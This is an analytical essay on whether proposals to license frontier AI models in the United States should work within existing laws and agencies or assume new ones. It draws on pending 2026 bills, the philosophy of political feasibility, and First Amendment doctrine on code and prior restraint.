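# Should AI governance proposals assume existing legal and institutional constraints?

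## The question and the constraints at issue

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023 much of the debate has concerned frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, and what a developer should have to do before releasing one. Anyone who proposes rules for these models must decide which constraints to accept. Some people work within existing laws, agencies and procedures, while others start from what the risk requires and assume that legislators will create whatever the plan needs. This choice is a practical one in the United States because Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and members of both parties are now drafting several.

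### One licence, drafted twice

Suppose two people draft a pre-release licensing rule for the United States, under which a developer may release a model only after a public body approves it.

The first drafter gives the job to the Commerce Department, home of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal office that tests models, and relies only on powers that officials hold today. Those powers are limited for this purpose. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to new models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. They may also decline. The order disclaims any authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according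 to the text quoted in Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. A drafter who wants compulsory approval therefore has to look for the authority in older law. Export controls are one candidate because they have already taken models offline. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic said the controls forced it to halt access to two of its models on June 12, and that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. This drafter assumes that export powers extend to the routine approval of models and that CAISI's present staff can do the testing. The plan also needs a president who wants the reviews to continue.

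The second drafter asks Congress for a new regulator that can refuse licences, so this draft doesn't depend on stretching an old statute. But both chambers have to pass the bill, the president has to sign it (or Congress has to override him), and the new agency has to find money and people who understand the models, all before the models that worry the drafter reach the market. Both drafts also face the separate question of whether the Constitution allows government to license models.

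Both are governance proposals, meaning plans for who should control the development or release of AI systems, how, and for what purpose. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a similar definition and includes voluntary measures, so a company's internal safety policy also counts.

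"Frontier model" is harder to define in a statute, because the frontier moves and a legal duty needs a fixed threshold. Drafters have mostly based the threshold on computing power or money. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would cover only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) objects that such measures are attractive because they are easy to define, but are often poor proxies for harm. One model can write children's stories, screen job applicants and produce insecure code,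 and a regulator can learn little about any of these uses from the model's size. Anyone who licenses by compute is therefore already assuming, before considering law or politics, that the danger lies in a model's general capability and that compute tracks that capability.

### Six kinds of constraint

People who call a proposal unrealistic can mean different things. The table sorts the obstacles by who could remove them. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates for the United States.

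| Kind of constraint | Who can change it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | Courts, by reading the text differently; Congress and three quarters of the states, by amendment | Years for a test case; often decades for an amendment |
| Statutory | Congress and the president | Months if both are eager, more often years |
| Administrative | The president, for orders; agencies, for their own rules | Days for an order; weeks for an urgent rule, a year or more for an ordinary one |
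| International | Other governments, each by its own consent | Years, and any of them may refuse |
| Institutional capacity | Congress, through budgets; agencies, through hiring | A budget cycle for money, longer for expertise |
| Political will | Voters, officeholders and events | Unpredictable; an election can shift it in a day |

The First Amendment is one constitutional constraint. Hawaii and California passed laws against election deepfakes, but federal courts blocked both because their breadth could chill parody and satire (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). A state legislature can respond to such a ruling with a narrower law, but it can't overturn the ruling, even with a large majority. A constitutional amendment could, but one is unlikely, since the last amendment that Congress proposed and the states ratified within the same generation dates from 1971.

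CAISI illustrates the statutory kind. It began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, under a Biden executive order, and a House discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give it a basis in statute for the first time, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Until Congress passes such a law, CAISI has no licensing power. That could take years. Four senators published a framework for licensing frontier models in April 2024 and later turned it into a bill, but two and a half years after the framework appeared, there was still no law.

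The disclaimer in the June order is an administrative constraint. Trump or a successor could remove it by signing another order, but that could not create a power that Congress never granted. Agencies can also act quickly when they want to. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centers. The rule came 18 days after the first press reports of a spy scandal around the chipmaker Nvidia, although officials may have started work on it earlier.

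Some constraints are international. An American licensing office cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing, in China, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run. Congress can keep such a model off federal devices, and a bill introduced in October 2026 would do that.

Capacity depends partly on funding. CAISI's appropriation is $15 million. The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

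A lack of political will can defeat a measure that faces no other obstacle. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, sponsored a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee approved it without dissent. Then a White House office wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the primary vote.

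Political will is the hardest of the six to forecast, and it has already shifted more than once. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before the federal government turned against regulation and began to oppose state laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any statute as uncertain under divided government. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on which core ideas should go into a final bill.

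All six are what philosophers who write about feasibility call soft constraints. They make success less likely but don't rule it out, whereas a law of physics would. They also affect one another. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the government is unlikely to have the capacity to govern AI effectively without the political will to attract and keep technical staff.

### Two approaches, and the mixtures between them

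The existing-arrangements approach is to design proposals that present laws, agencies and procedures could carry out with little change. The best argument for it is that new laws may come too late. If dangerous models arrive before Congress acts, only existing powers will be available to deal with them. When the US government wanted two models taken offline in June 2026, it used a power it already had. Courts and legislatures also have long experience in checking such powers, but would have none with a new regulator. And much of the harm from AI occurs in hiring, lending, housing or legal work, where sector-specific rules already apply. Wang and colleagues describe this camp as warning against needlessly recreating existing regulation. Their own first recommendation, to regulate the uses and impacts of systems rather than their technical specifications, leans toward the same position.

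Supporters of the new-institutions approach start from what the risk requires and assume that the needed laws or bodies will follow. They can reply that a measure cut back to fit existing arrangements may no longer do its job. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework built around a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block deployment, and developers could release their models if it missed its deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on CAISI's capacity. Existing tools may also suit the new technology poorly. An auditor can test a credit-scoring system against the one task it was built for. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model has no such task, so audits lose their clear target, their bounded scope and much of their reproducibility.

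Constraints also change, so a drafter who asks only for what this year's Congress would accept has nothing ready if the next Congress would accept more. Some advocates go further and want AI development to wait until laws are in place. Phil Aroneanu, director of Irreplaceable, which campaigns to halt all frontier development, told AP that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good legislation.

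Much of this disagreement is about facts. It is reasonable to wait for a new regulator if serious harm is ten years off, but probably not if it is one year off. It also matters whether a modest rule now makes a stronger rule more likely later or takes its place, and people on both sides tend to assume the answer that suits them.

Most real proposals mix the approaches, usually by asking for a new statute that gives the work to an existing department. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10, 2026, comes close to pre-release licensing. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine covered models before release for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological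 or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations before deployment. According to MeriTalk, however, they could go ahead if the government failed to complete its review in time, so the bill would remove the statutory constraint but not the capacity constraint.

Other proposals would place oversight in different parts of the government. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory evaluation program inside the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with rules due 90 days after enactment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a cabinet secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could demand an expedited hearing at which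 the secretary would bear the burden of justifying the restriction, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would give the executive branch less power, since CNA reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model.

### What five proposals took for granted

The CSET study of November 2025 is the most systematic attempt to bring such assumptions into the open. Narayanan and colleagues took five American proposals from different quarters:

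- OpenAI's 2023 statement of its approach to frontier risk;
- *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups;
- *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by 24 scholars;
- SB-1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024;
- the senators' framework of April 2024, on extreme risks.

They asked four questions about each proposal: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. They left out when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their steps.

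In this study, an assumption is a condition that must be true for the proposal to work. The researchers found assumptions by checking the four answers against one another. The "why" shows which risks the drafters think important and who they think should have primary oversight. The researchers compared "who" with "how" to ask whether the named actors exist, or will exist, and can use the tools assigned to them. They compared "how" with "why" and "what" to ask whether the tools would achieve the aim. Under the senators' framework, for example, an oversight entity would grant tiered licences based on how models perform in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The plan works only if the entity exists, its staff can judge the tests, and the tests detect the danger.

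| Assumption | Proposals that share it, of five |
|---|---|
| Safety and risk-management standards are necessary | 5 |
| Developers, users and government must share information | 5 |
| Government should do most of the oversight | 4 |
| Government has the talent and capacity for technical tasks | 4 |
| A third-party auditing industry exists and can do the work | 4 |
| Developers can turn high-level guidance into practice | 4 |
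| Incident-reporting frameworks are necessary | 3 |
| Preventing the leak or theft of models is an effective technique | 3 |
| Licensing frontier systems is useful | 2 |

The five proposals agree most about processes and least about techniques. Watermarking, tracing harms to their source and monitoring customers' use of computing power each appear in only two or three of them, and not always the same ones. People who fear the same danger can also disagree about the remedy. The scholars and the drafters of SB-1047 both feared catastrophe, but only the scholars asked for licences.

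Some assumptions appear in only one proposal. OpenAI's was the only one to leave most oversight to industry, and the only one to manage risk at deployment rather than during development or over a system's whole life. Only SB-1047 assumed that a developer can shut a model down completely and that a computing provider can cut off a customer. That idea has since spread, and AP reports that some members of Congress want to preserve a "kill switch".

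Narayanan and colleagues do not judge the merit of any proposal. They advise investing in what several proposals need, such as channels for sharing information, because that spending is useful whichever plan prevails. This advice is reasonable, but the study's counts of how many proposals agree are limited evidence. Five proposals are a small sample, a blank in the study's tables means only that a proposal doesn't address the point, and four drafters can share a false assumption. The study also cites research on auditors who lack independence and on poorly scoped audit standards, which suggests that the auditing industry, on which four of the five proposals rely, cannot yet do the work they assign to it.

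The study also covers the six constraints unevenly. Its shared assumptions deal at length with capacity, and include political will as one of the things capacity depends on. None of them concerns legal authority, meaning whether any official has the power to do what a proposal asks and whether a court would let the official use it. The researchers also could not tell whether the proposals' authors believed the assumptions already held or expected them to hold later. They wrote every assumption in the present tense, and explain in a footnote that the proposals did not specify a sequence.

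## What it means to call a proposal infeasible

A critic who calls a licensing rule infeasible may mean that nobody could ever carry it out, that nobody could do so soon, or that nobody in power wants to. These claims need different evidence, and some are better reasons than others for dropping the proposal. In the survey *The feasibility issue*, Southwood notes that political philosophers gave feasibility almost no sustained attention until recently. They now have several rival accounts of it.

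### Ruling out and ranking

Much of the recent debate responds to Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, who in *Political Feasibility* (2012) treat feasibility as a relation between agents, the actions and outcomes they pursue, and their historical circumstances. They propose two tests, which Hamlin quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017).

The binary test concerns hard constraints, which are limits that hold always and everywhere, such as the laws of logic and physics. An agent can feasibly bring about an outcome only if doing so would not conflict with any of them. A theory that promised every citizen more than the average national income would fail this test. So would a statute that let developers release only models that score above the average of all released models. Hardly anything proposed for frontier AI fails in this way, although in some cases nobody can yet tell. Hamlin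 points out that people in the early twentieth century would have judged space flight infeasible on what they knew, though no law of nature prevented it. Similarly, a licensing rule may need a test that reveals whether a model would behave differently once released. If no reliable test exists today, a drafter can't be sure whether researchers will ever find one.

The scalar test compares options in the light of soft constraints. Agent X can more feasibly bring about outcome O₁ than agent Y can bring about O₂ when

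P(O₁ | X tries) > P(O₂ | Y tries),

where both probabilities take account of the money, institutions, culture and opposition that each agent faces. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, thinks that this is the more useful test, because a purely binary notion is "all but useless in politics". Governments rarely need a philosopher to tell them that something is logically impossible. They need to know how their options compare, and feasibility is then one consideration to weigh along with how desirable each outcome is and what the attempt puts at risk.

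A low score therefore doesn't settle what to do. In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) imagines strikers who must choose between demanding a 20% raise, which they probably won't get, and a 10% raise, which they probably will. If they are desperately poor, they should ask for 10%, but if they can afford to lose, they might reasonably gamble. He also imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck. You should obviously draw, even though the chance of success is one in 52. Gilabert concludes that it's a mistake to fix a probability below which every option counts as infeasible. But in the card case you lose nothing by drawing and have no better alternative, whereas an advocate who spends a legislative session on a licensing bill gives up whatever else the session could have produced.

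A feasibility test that considers outcomes one at a time is incomplete. Hamlin stresses that several actions can each be feasible alone but not together. A small testing office might have enough people to evaluate new models, write standards for auditors, or investigate incidents, but too few to do all three.

### Feasible now, and feasible after preparation

Lawford-Smith distinguishes what an agent can do immediately from what they can become able to do, and thinks that feasibility claims should often include the second. Her example is someone who knows no Portuguese, who can't speak it today but can enrol in a class today. Similarly, if a group of Australians haven't registered to vote but could do so with an online form, it would be odd to call their voting in the next election infeasible.

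Gilabert argues that when a demanding principle conflicts with a soft constraint, people may have a "dynamic" duty to extend what they are able to do, so that they can meet the principle later. On this view, a legislator who favours licensing but thinks the government has too few experts to run it has a reason to vote for salaries and training now. Many people who reject licensing as premature could accept this spending, which would weaken their objection in a few years.

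Soft constraints can change a great deal. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, cites surveys in which support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014. He also describes "sunrise" laws, which legislators pass now but which take effect many years later, giving would-be opponents time to adjust. Similarly, the French government decided in 2017 to end sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2040.

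Silva's examples took or will take decades, but people who want to license frontier models usually think they have much less time. For them, a claim that licensing could become feasible needs a date. If training enough evaluators takes five years and the dangerous models arrive in two, the preparatory steps are still worth taking for later models, but they would come too late to address the risk that motivated the proposal. Silva concedes to critics that nobody can judge what will be feasible centuries from now, though he defends estimates over a few decades. AI policy needs estimates over a few years, but the technology and the politics have both changed so quickly that I expect these estimates to be poor too.

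### Success, if they try

The scalar test needs the phrase "if they try" because feasibility isn't just the probability that something will happen. Southwood observes that Australia is virtually certain not to invade Tuvalu, even though an invasion would be perfectly feasible. In 2007, Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood proposed that an outcome is feasible for an agent who would be reasonably likely to achieve it by trying. Under this definition, people can't make a task infeasible simply by refusing to do it.

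Suppose legislators have a 5% chance of trying to pass a licensing statute and a 50% chance of succeeding if they try. The numbers are invented, and no bill passes unless someone tries to pass it. Compare this statute with one that only requires developers to report incidents.

| | Licensing statute | Reporting statute |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that legislators try | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of passage if they try | 50% | 40% |
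| Overall chance of passage | 2.5% | 20% |

The licensing statute is more feasible than the reporting statute by the scalar test, but the reporting statute is eight times as likely to become law. Legislators deciding whether to attempt the licensing statute should look at its 50% chance of passing if they try, since the 5% chance that they try is only a forecast of the decision they are now making. A research group with time to draft one bill should care more about the statute's 2.5% overall chance of becoming law.

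The separate figures also show where effort would help. Raising the chance that legislators try by one percentage point adds half a point to the licensing statute's overall chance, while raising its chance of success once they try by one point adds a twentieth of a point. Advocates of this statute should therefore look for sponsors, and work on the text mainly where a change would win over a sponsor.

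The example treats the legislature as a single agent. Lawford-Smith allows this for groups that have a procedure for deciding together. A fruit pickers' union can pick a vineyard before the grapes spoil, but a set of strangers does not have that option when only one of them is willing. A legislature has such a procedure, but competing AI developers may not, even when each would stop work if the others did. The chance of success also depends on which agent is trying. Silva explains that an agent's soft constraints include other people's motivation but not the agent's own. For one senator acting alone, her colleagues' reluctance is an obstacle, so her chance of success if she tries is far below 50%. Advocates should say whose attempt they have in mind, because that choice can make the same bill look easy or hopeless.

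In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, David Wiens (2014) objects that the conditional account ignores barriers to trying. He argues that people sometimes have respectable reasons to hold back. When the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate, even well-meaning agents may be unable to bring themselves to act, and he suggests that this happened with international economic cooperation between the world wars. If the 5% in the example reflects a fear of that kind, then it belongs in an assessment of feasibility, but the conditional account excludes it by assuming that the attempt is made. In Southwood's example, the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he can't even try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. He would succeed if he tried, but most people would hesitate to call the rescue feasible. Gilabert has since amended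 his definition to require that the agent "can indeed try".

Wiens proposes treating motivation as a resource, alongside money, technology and institutions. On this account, an outcome is feasible only if people could reach it with the resources they have, or with those they could obtain by converting or investing them. This fits the way officials talk, since they may call a policy infeasible even when it is logically and physically possible. Wiens quotes a former Indian civil servant who called anything beyond voluntary emission cuts "not feasible" because, with the technology of the time, it would have severely constrained growth. Southwood notes that the account states only a necessary condition, since winning ten lotteries in one day is compatible with anybody's resources. Silva replies that resources belong to particular agents. An American president and a congressional majority, for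 example, need far less time and money to reform health care than a group of volunteers does.

I doubt that either side can win this argument outright, because "feasible" doesn't have one meaning. An outcome is feasible if somebody could competently bring it about while certain facts stay as they are, and people hold different facts fixed for different purposes. An advocate deciding whether to seek votes this month should hold the present Congress fixed, and if it won't pass a licensing bill, she has a good reason not to spend the month on one. If she is deciding whether to build public support over ten years, she should not hold it fixed, and its refusal to pass the bill now has little bearing on her decision. So "licensing is infeasible" has no definite moral weight until the speaker adds which facts are held fixed. The existing-arrangements and new-institutions approaches hold different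 facts fixed, and each side can call its own choice realistic. The drawback of this view is that it gives no rule for choosing which facts to hold fixed.

People also misjudge feasibility in more ordinary ways. Southwood says they confuse "infeasible" with "unlikely", call a thing infeasible because they think it wrong, and reject a proposal because a more demanding version of it would fail. His example of the last mistake is someone who dismisses a carbon-neutral economy after showing only that one without higher petrol prices is infeasible. Similarly, a critic might show that no agency could license models without delaying some releases, and conclude that no agency could license models at all.

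### "Ought implies can"

Critics of ambitious proposals often rely on the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, reconstructs an argument of this kind against a theory of justice that would have doctors and janitors work their hardest for the same income. Applied to licensing, it runs:

1. If Congress ought to pass a licensing law, then it can pass one.
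2. Nothing could motivate Congress to pass one.
3. An agent that cannot be motivated to do something cannot do it.
4. So Congress cannot pass a licensing law, and it is not true that it ought to.

Some philosophers would reject the opening premise. G. A. Cohen held that fundamental principles of justice don't depend on what people are able to do. But as Wiens says, those principles are about what to think rather than what to do, so they offer little help to someone writing a bill.

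The claim that nothing could motivate Congress to act is usually exaggerated. The evidence is typically that Congress has not acted and its leaders are reluctant, which supports little more than a forecast for the current session. Members who oppose licensing are mostly just unwilling to support it, as they would be with any bill they dislike.

David Estlund argues that being unable to motivate yourself to do something doesn't make you unable to do it. According to Wiens, Estlund holds that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. His example is Bill, who is so selfish that he can't bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish by the road. Bill is physically able to take it elsewhere, and his selfishness doesn't release him from the duty to do so. By the same reasoning, a majority that would pass a licensing law if it voted for one is able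 to pass it, however firmly its members dislike the idea.

Gilabert doubts that the example proves so much. Bill seems unwilling, rather than unable, to change. The convincing cases of people who can't will something are phobias and compulsions, which Estlund sets aside and allows may cancel a duty. Gilabert adds that intentional action requires willing, so somebody who can't will an act can't intentionally do it. Wiens argues for a narrower exception, in which motivational limits do restrict duty when the agent has tried in good faith to overcome them. These replies would save the argument against licensing only if Congress had some deep incapacity, or had made an honest effort and failed. Congress doesn't meet the second condition, because it has never brought a licensing bill to a vote.

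So "ought implies can" doesn't give Congress a general release from a duty to regulate, but it doesn't follow that a drafter should recommend licensing. Estlund distinguishes institutional principles, which tell people to build certain institutions and comply with them, from institutional proposals, which recommend institutions in light of how people are likely to behave. He accepts that a proposal fails if people are too unlikely to do their part. A plan for governing frontier models is normally advice to officials about what to do next, which makes it a proposal in his sense. In the earlier example, the drafter could be right to blame Congress for the 5% and still have given poor advice if everything depended on Congress behaving better.

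The principle has more force against duties that an agency can't perform. If a statute requires the only office that tests models to examine fifty in a month, and the office has ten evaluators, it will fail even if it is willing to comply. But the office may be unable to comply because the legislature is unwilling to pay for more staff, which makes it harder to say what anyone should recommend.

### Professor Procrastinate and the unfunded agency

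Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a puzzle of this form in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book, and he is the best person to do it. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. He is able to write it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and no review will appear, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less expert will write an adequate review. The puzzle is whether he should accept.

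Possibilists say he should accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and then write. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he should decline, because what matters is what he would actually do after accepting. Actualists can agree that he ought to accept and write, as a package, while denying that he ought to accept. Possibilists find this hard to believe, since nobody can accept and write without accepting.

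Suppose that a legislature could pass a licensing law and fund the agency that grants the licences, which would be the best outcome, but the drafter has good evidence that it will pass the law and refuse the money. Depending on how the law treats missed deadlines, the agency will then either delay harmless models along with dangerous ones or let through unexamined models that the public believes have been examined. A reporting law would do less than a funded licensing system but would need few staff, and the legislature will pass only one of the two laws. This separation of lawmaking from funding is familiar in the United States, where Congress authorizes spending in one law and appropriates it in another. The proposed increase in CAISI's budget would have to pass both steps.

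A possibilist would recommend the licensing law together with the money, because the legislature can take both steps. The possibilist would also object that, on the actualist view, the legislature could escape any duty by being determined enough to neglect the next step. An actualist would recommend the reporting law, because the drafter expects the licensing law to produce the worst of the three results.

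Gilabert describes a similar case in politics and admits to being torn about it. Celeste, a gifted party leader, would do more for justice than her successor if she stayed on and performed at her best, but after so long in power she is more likely than her successor to become corrupt. It seems wrong for her to treat her possible corruption as outside her control, but also irresponsible to ignore it. If she steps down, he thinks she should still feel regret, work on her resolve, and try to change party rules to discourage corruption.

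It helps to distinguish the person who acts from the person who advises. Southwood remarks that an editor concluding that Procrastinate won't finish in time is quite different from Procrastinate excusing himself on that ground. *Making sense of feasibility constraints*, a later article, similarly criticizes the leading accounts for describing an agent's limits from the outside, when people who have to act need an account from their own point of view. An outside drafter has no vote on the budget, so the legislature's refusal is a fact to her, much like a shortage of engineers. I think she should follow the actualist and recommend the reporting law. Legislators can't use the same argument about themselves, because a member who says "we shouldn't license models, because we would never fund the agency" is describing a choice that is still partly hers.

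This answer depends on an accurate forecast. "The legislature will not fund it" is a much stronger claim than "the legislature has not funded it yet", and an adviser who wrongly predicts a refusal gives up the best outcome unnecessarily. When the forecast is quite uncertain, she has to compare the modest and ambitious proposals by their expected effects.

She may also be able to change her options by redrafting the bill. It could let the agency keep fees from applicants, or it could impose a reporting duty at once and start the licensing duty only after Congress has appropriated a stated sum. With that trigger, the licensing duty could not take effect unfunded, which rules out the worst outcome and keeps the best one possible. But opponents could block licensing indefinitely by withholding the money, without having to vote against it.

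### Ideal theory and advice to governments

The dispute over what to hold fixed has an older parallel in political philosophy. John Rawls began with what he called ideal theory, which works out the principles of a just society assuming that people comply with them and conditions are favourable. Non-ideal theory deals with injustice, non-compliance and bad conditions, and Rawls thought it needed the ideal as a guide. Amartya Sen replied that governments choose between available options, and that people can judge one option more just than another without knowing what perfect justice is.

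Wiens also questions the use of ideals as long-term targets, arguing that we can't reasonably expect reforms aimed at an ideal to lead to the best feasible state. He advises philosophers to study real social failures instead. A drafter who took this advice would begin with a particular incident and ask what allowed it before designing a complete regulator. Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Feasibility constraints for political theories*, thinks most criticism of ideal theory is unjustified, but she too holds that theories meant to guide action must take feasibility seriously.

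Gilabert shows how an ideal can be useful without being the recommendation. He distinguishes which outcome would be best if every option were feasible from what to do under present constraints. Knowing the best outcome helps rank the options that are feasible now, and prepares people to act if the best one later becomes feasible. This seems right to me for advice to governments. A drafter who believes full licensing would be best can record it as a standard, recommend a smaller measure this year, and check that the smaller measure doesn't make full licensing harder to achieve.

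Southwood points out that unrealistic assumptions and unrealistic demands are separate faults. A theory can idealize people without demanding anything infeasible. Voluntary testing schemes for AI, for example, seem realistic because they require little from Congress and no new powers, but they protect the public only if the developers of the most dangerous models volunteer. Relying on those developers to volunteer is close to Rawls's assumption of full compliance. A licensing statute with inspections and fines is much harder to enact, but its drafters expect some developers to break the rules.

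## Legal limits on licensing AI models before release

A licensing statute passed by Congress would still have to survive lawsuits from the developers it covered. Careful drafting can defeat some of the likely challenges, but others depend on how judges interpret the Constitution, which the text of a bill can't settle.

### The 2023 licensing proposal

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues made an early and detailed case for licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted governments to start by developing safety standards and learning more about what developers were doing. Governments could then secure compliance through voluntary certification, binding standards backed by fines, or licences. Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were suitable only for the highest-risk activities, where other regulation looked inadequate, and warned that licensing the systems of 2023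 might burden developers more than the risk justified.

Their deployment licence resembles drug approval. A developer would have to show that a new model met safety standards before releasing it widely, and keep meeting them afterwards. They also suggested a licence for development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers often use models internally first. An applicant might have to protect its systems against theft and assess the risks before starting a training run. American law already controls some activities this early. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

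The plan depends on a public body that can demand information, inspect sites, order audits, impose fines, and refuse or revoke a licence. Anderljung and colleagues did not specify which agency, new or existing, should have these powers. No agency in the United States has them over AI models in general.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that a licensing requirement for releasing AI models can survive in American courts if Congress writes it well, but that a scheme to keep AI research secret would be much harder to defend. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and both men favour restricting dangerous models. Their favourable conclusion about licensing therefore needs more checking than their warnings about legal obstacles.

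### Whether releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think a court would probably extend it to the algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model, because people read, teach and discuss those algorithms. They expect that a court would not extend it to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A large model can have trillions of weights, which nobody can read as a message and which serve as instructions to a machine.

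Mark and Scher rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed a government licence to publish encryption software. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated his source code as expression. They read the panel as denying protection to object code, the version that only machines use, and they compare model weights to object code. The precedent is weaker than they suggest because, as the Third Circuit noted in February 2026, the panel expressed no opinion on object code and the Ninth Circuit later withdrew the decision.

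The Third Circuit's own ruling better supports a licensing law. New Jersey bars distributing files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed, which publishes gun files, argued that all computer code is protected expression. The judges disagreed and held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. A challenger must show that the law burdens a particular use of code that communicates ideas. Courts should consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and why. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint lacked these facts, so the judges never decided whether its files were speech.

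This test could give different results for different AI releases. A company that sells access to a model over the internet would struggle to show that its weights communicate anything, since its customers never see them. A laboratory that publishes weights with a paper, so that other researchers can study them, has a better argument that its weights do.

Developers could also rely on what models produce. People use models to write, and the Supreme Court has protected the right to receive information as well as the right to speak, even when the material is foreign propaganda. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect text a person creates with a model as that person's speech, without treating the model as a speaker. The digital-rights group EFF argues that restricting access to models raises the same speech concerns as the old encryption controls. But the encryption rules stopped Bernstein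 from publishing his own work, while a refused licence would leave users free to write the same things with another model or without one.

None of this is settled, because the Third Circuit's precedent binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, and most of the leading American developers are in California. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take its case, claiming that the appeals courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, and the petition was still pending on December 2 (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). The case concerns gun files, but if the Court takes it, the ruling could decide much of the question of when the First Amendment covers model weights.

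### Prior restraint and the standard of review

A prior restraint is an official ban on a communication before it takes place, and courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards. If releasing a model is speech, a licensing rule is a prior restraint by design, since the developer must stay silent until an official approves. Courts do allow some licences of this kind. From cases about parade permits, film censorship and adult businesses, Mark and Scher draw four safeguards:

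- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Courts are less strict about permits unrelated to content, such as permits to use a park, but officials still need adequate standards for granting or denying them.

Requiring the government to justify a refusal would change how the 2023 proposal works. Under that proposal, the developer has to show that its model meets the standards, so a model with inconclusive test results is not released. If the government had the burden of proof, inconclusive results would favour release. Who bears the burden could decide many cases while evaluators still understand models poorly. Mark and Scher want developers to make a case for safety and also want the government to have to justify any denial. A statute could partly reconcile the two by requiring the developer to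 run specified tests and file the results, and requiring the government to show that the results indicate danger.

How much the government has to prove depends on what the court decides about speech and about the rule's target.

| What the court finds | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Releasing the model isn't speech | A rational link between the rule and a legitimate aim |
| Release is speech, but the rule doesn't depend on content | A substantial link to an important aim (intermediate scrutiny) |
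| The rule depends on what a model can say | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule (strict scrutiny) |
| The rule forbids people to publish research | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm from publication |

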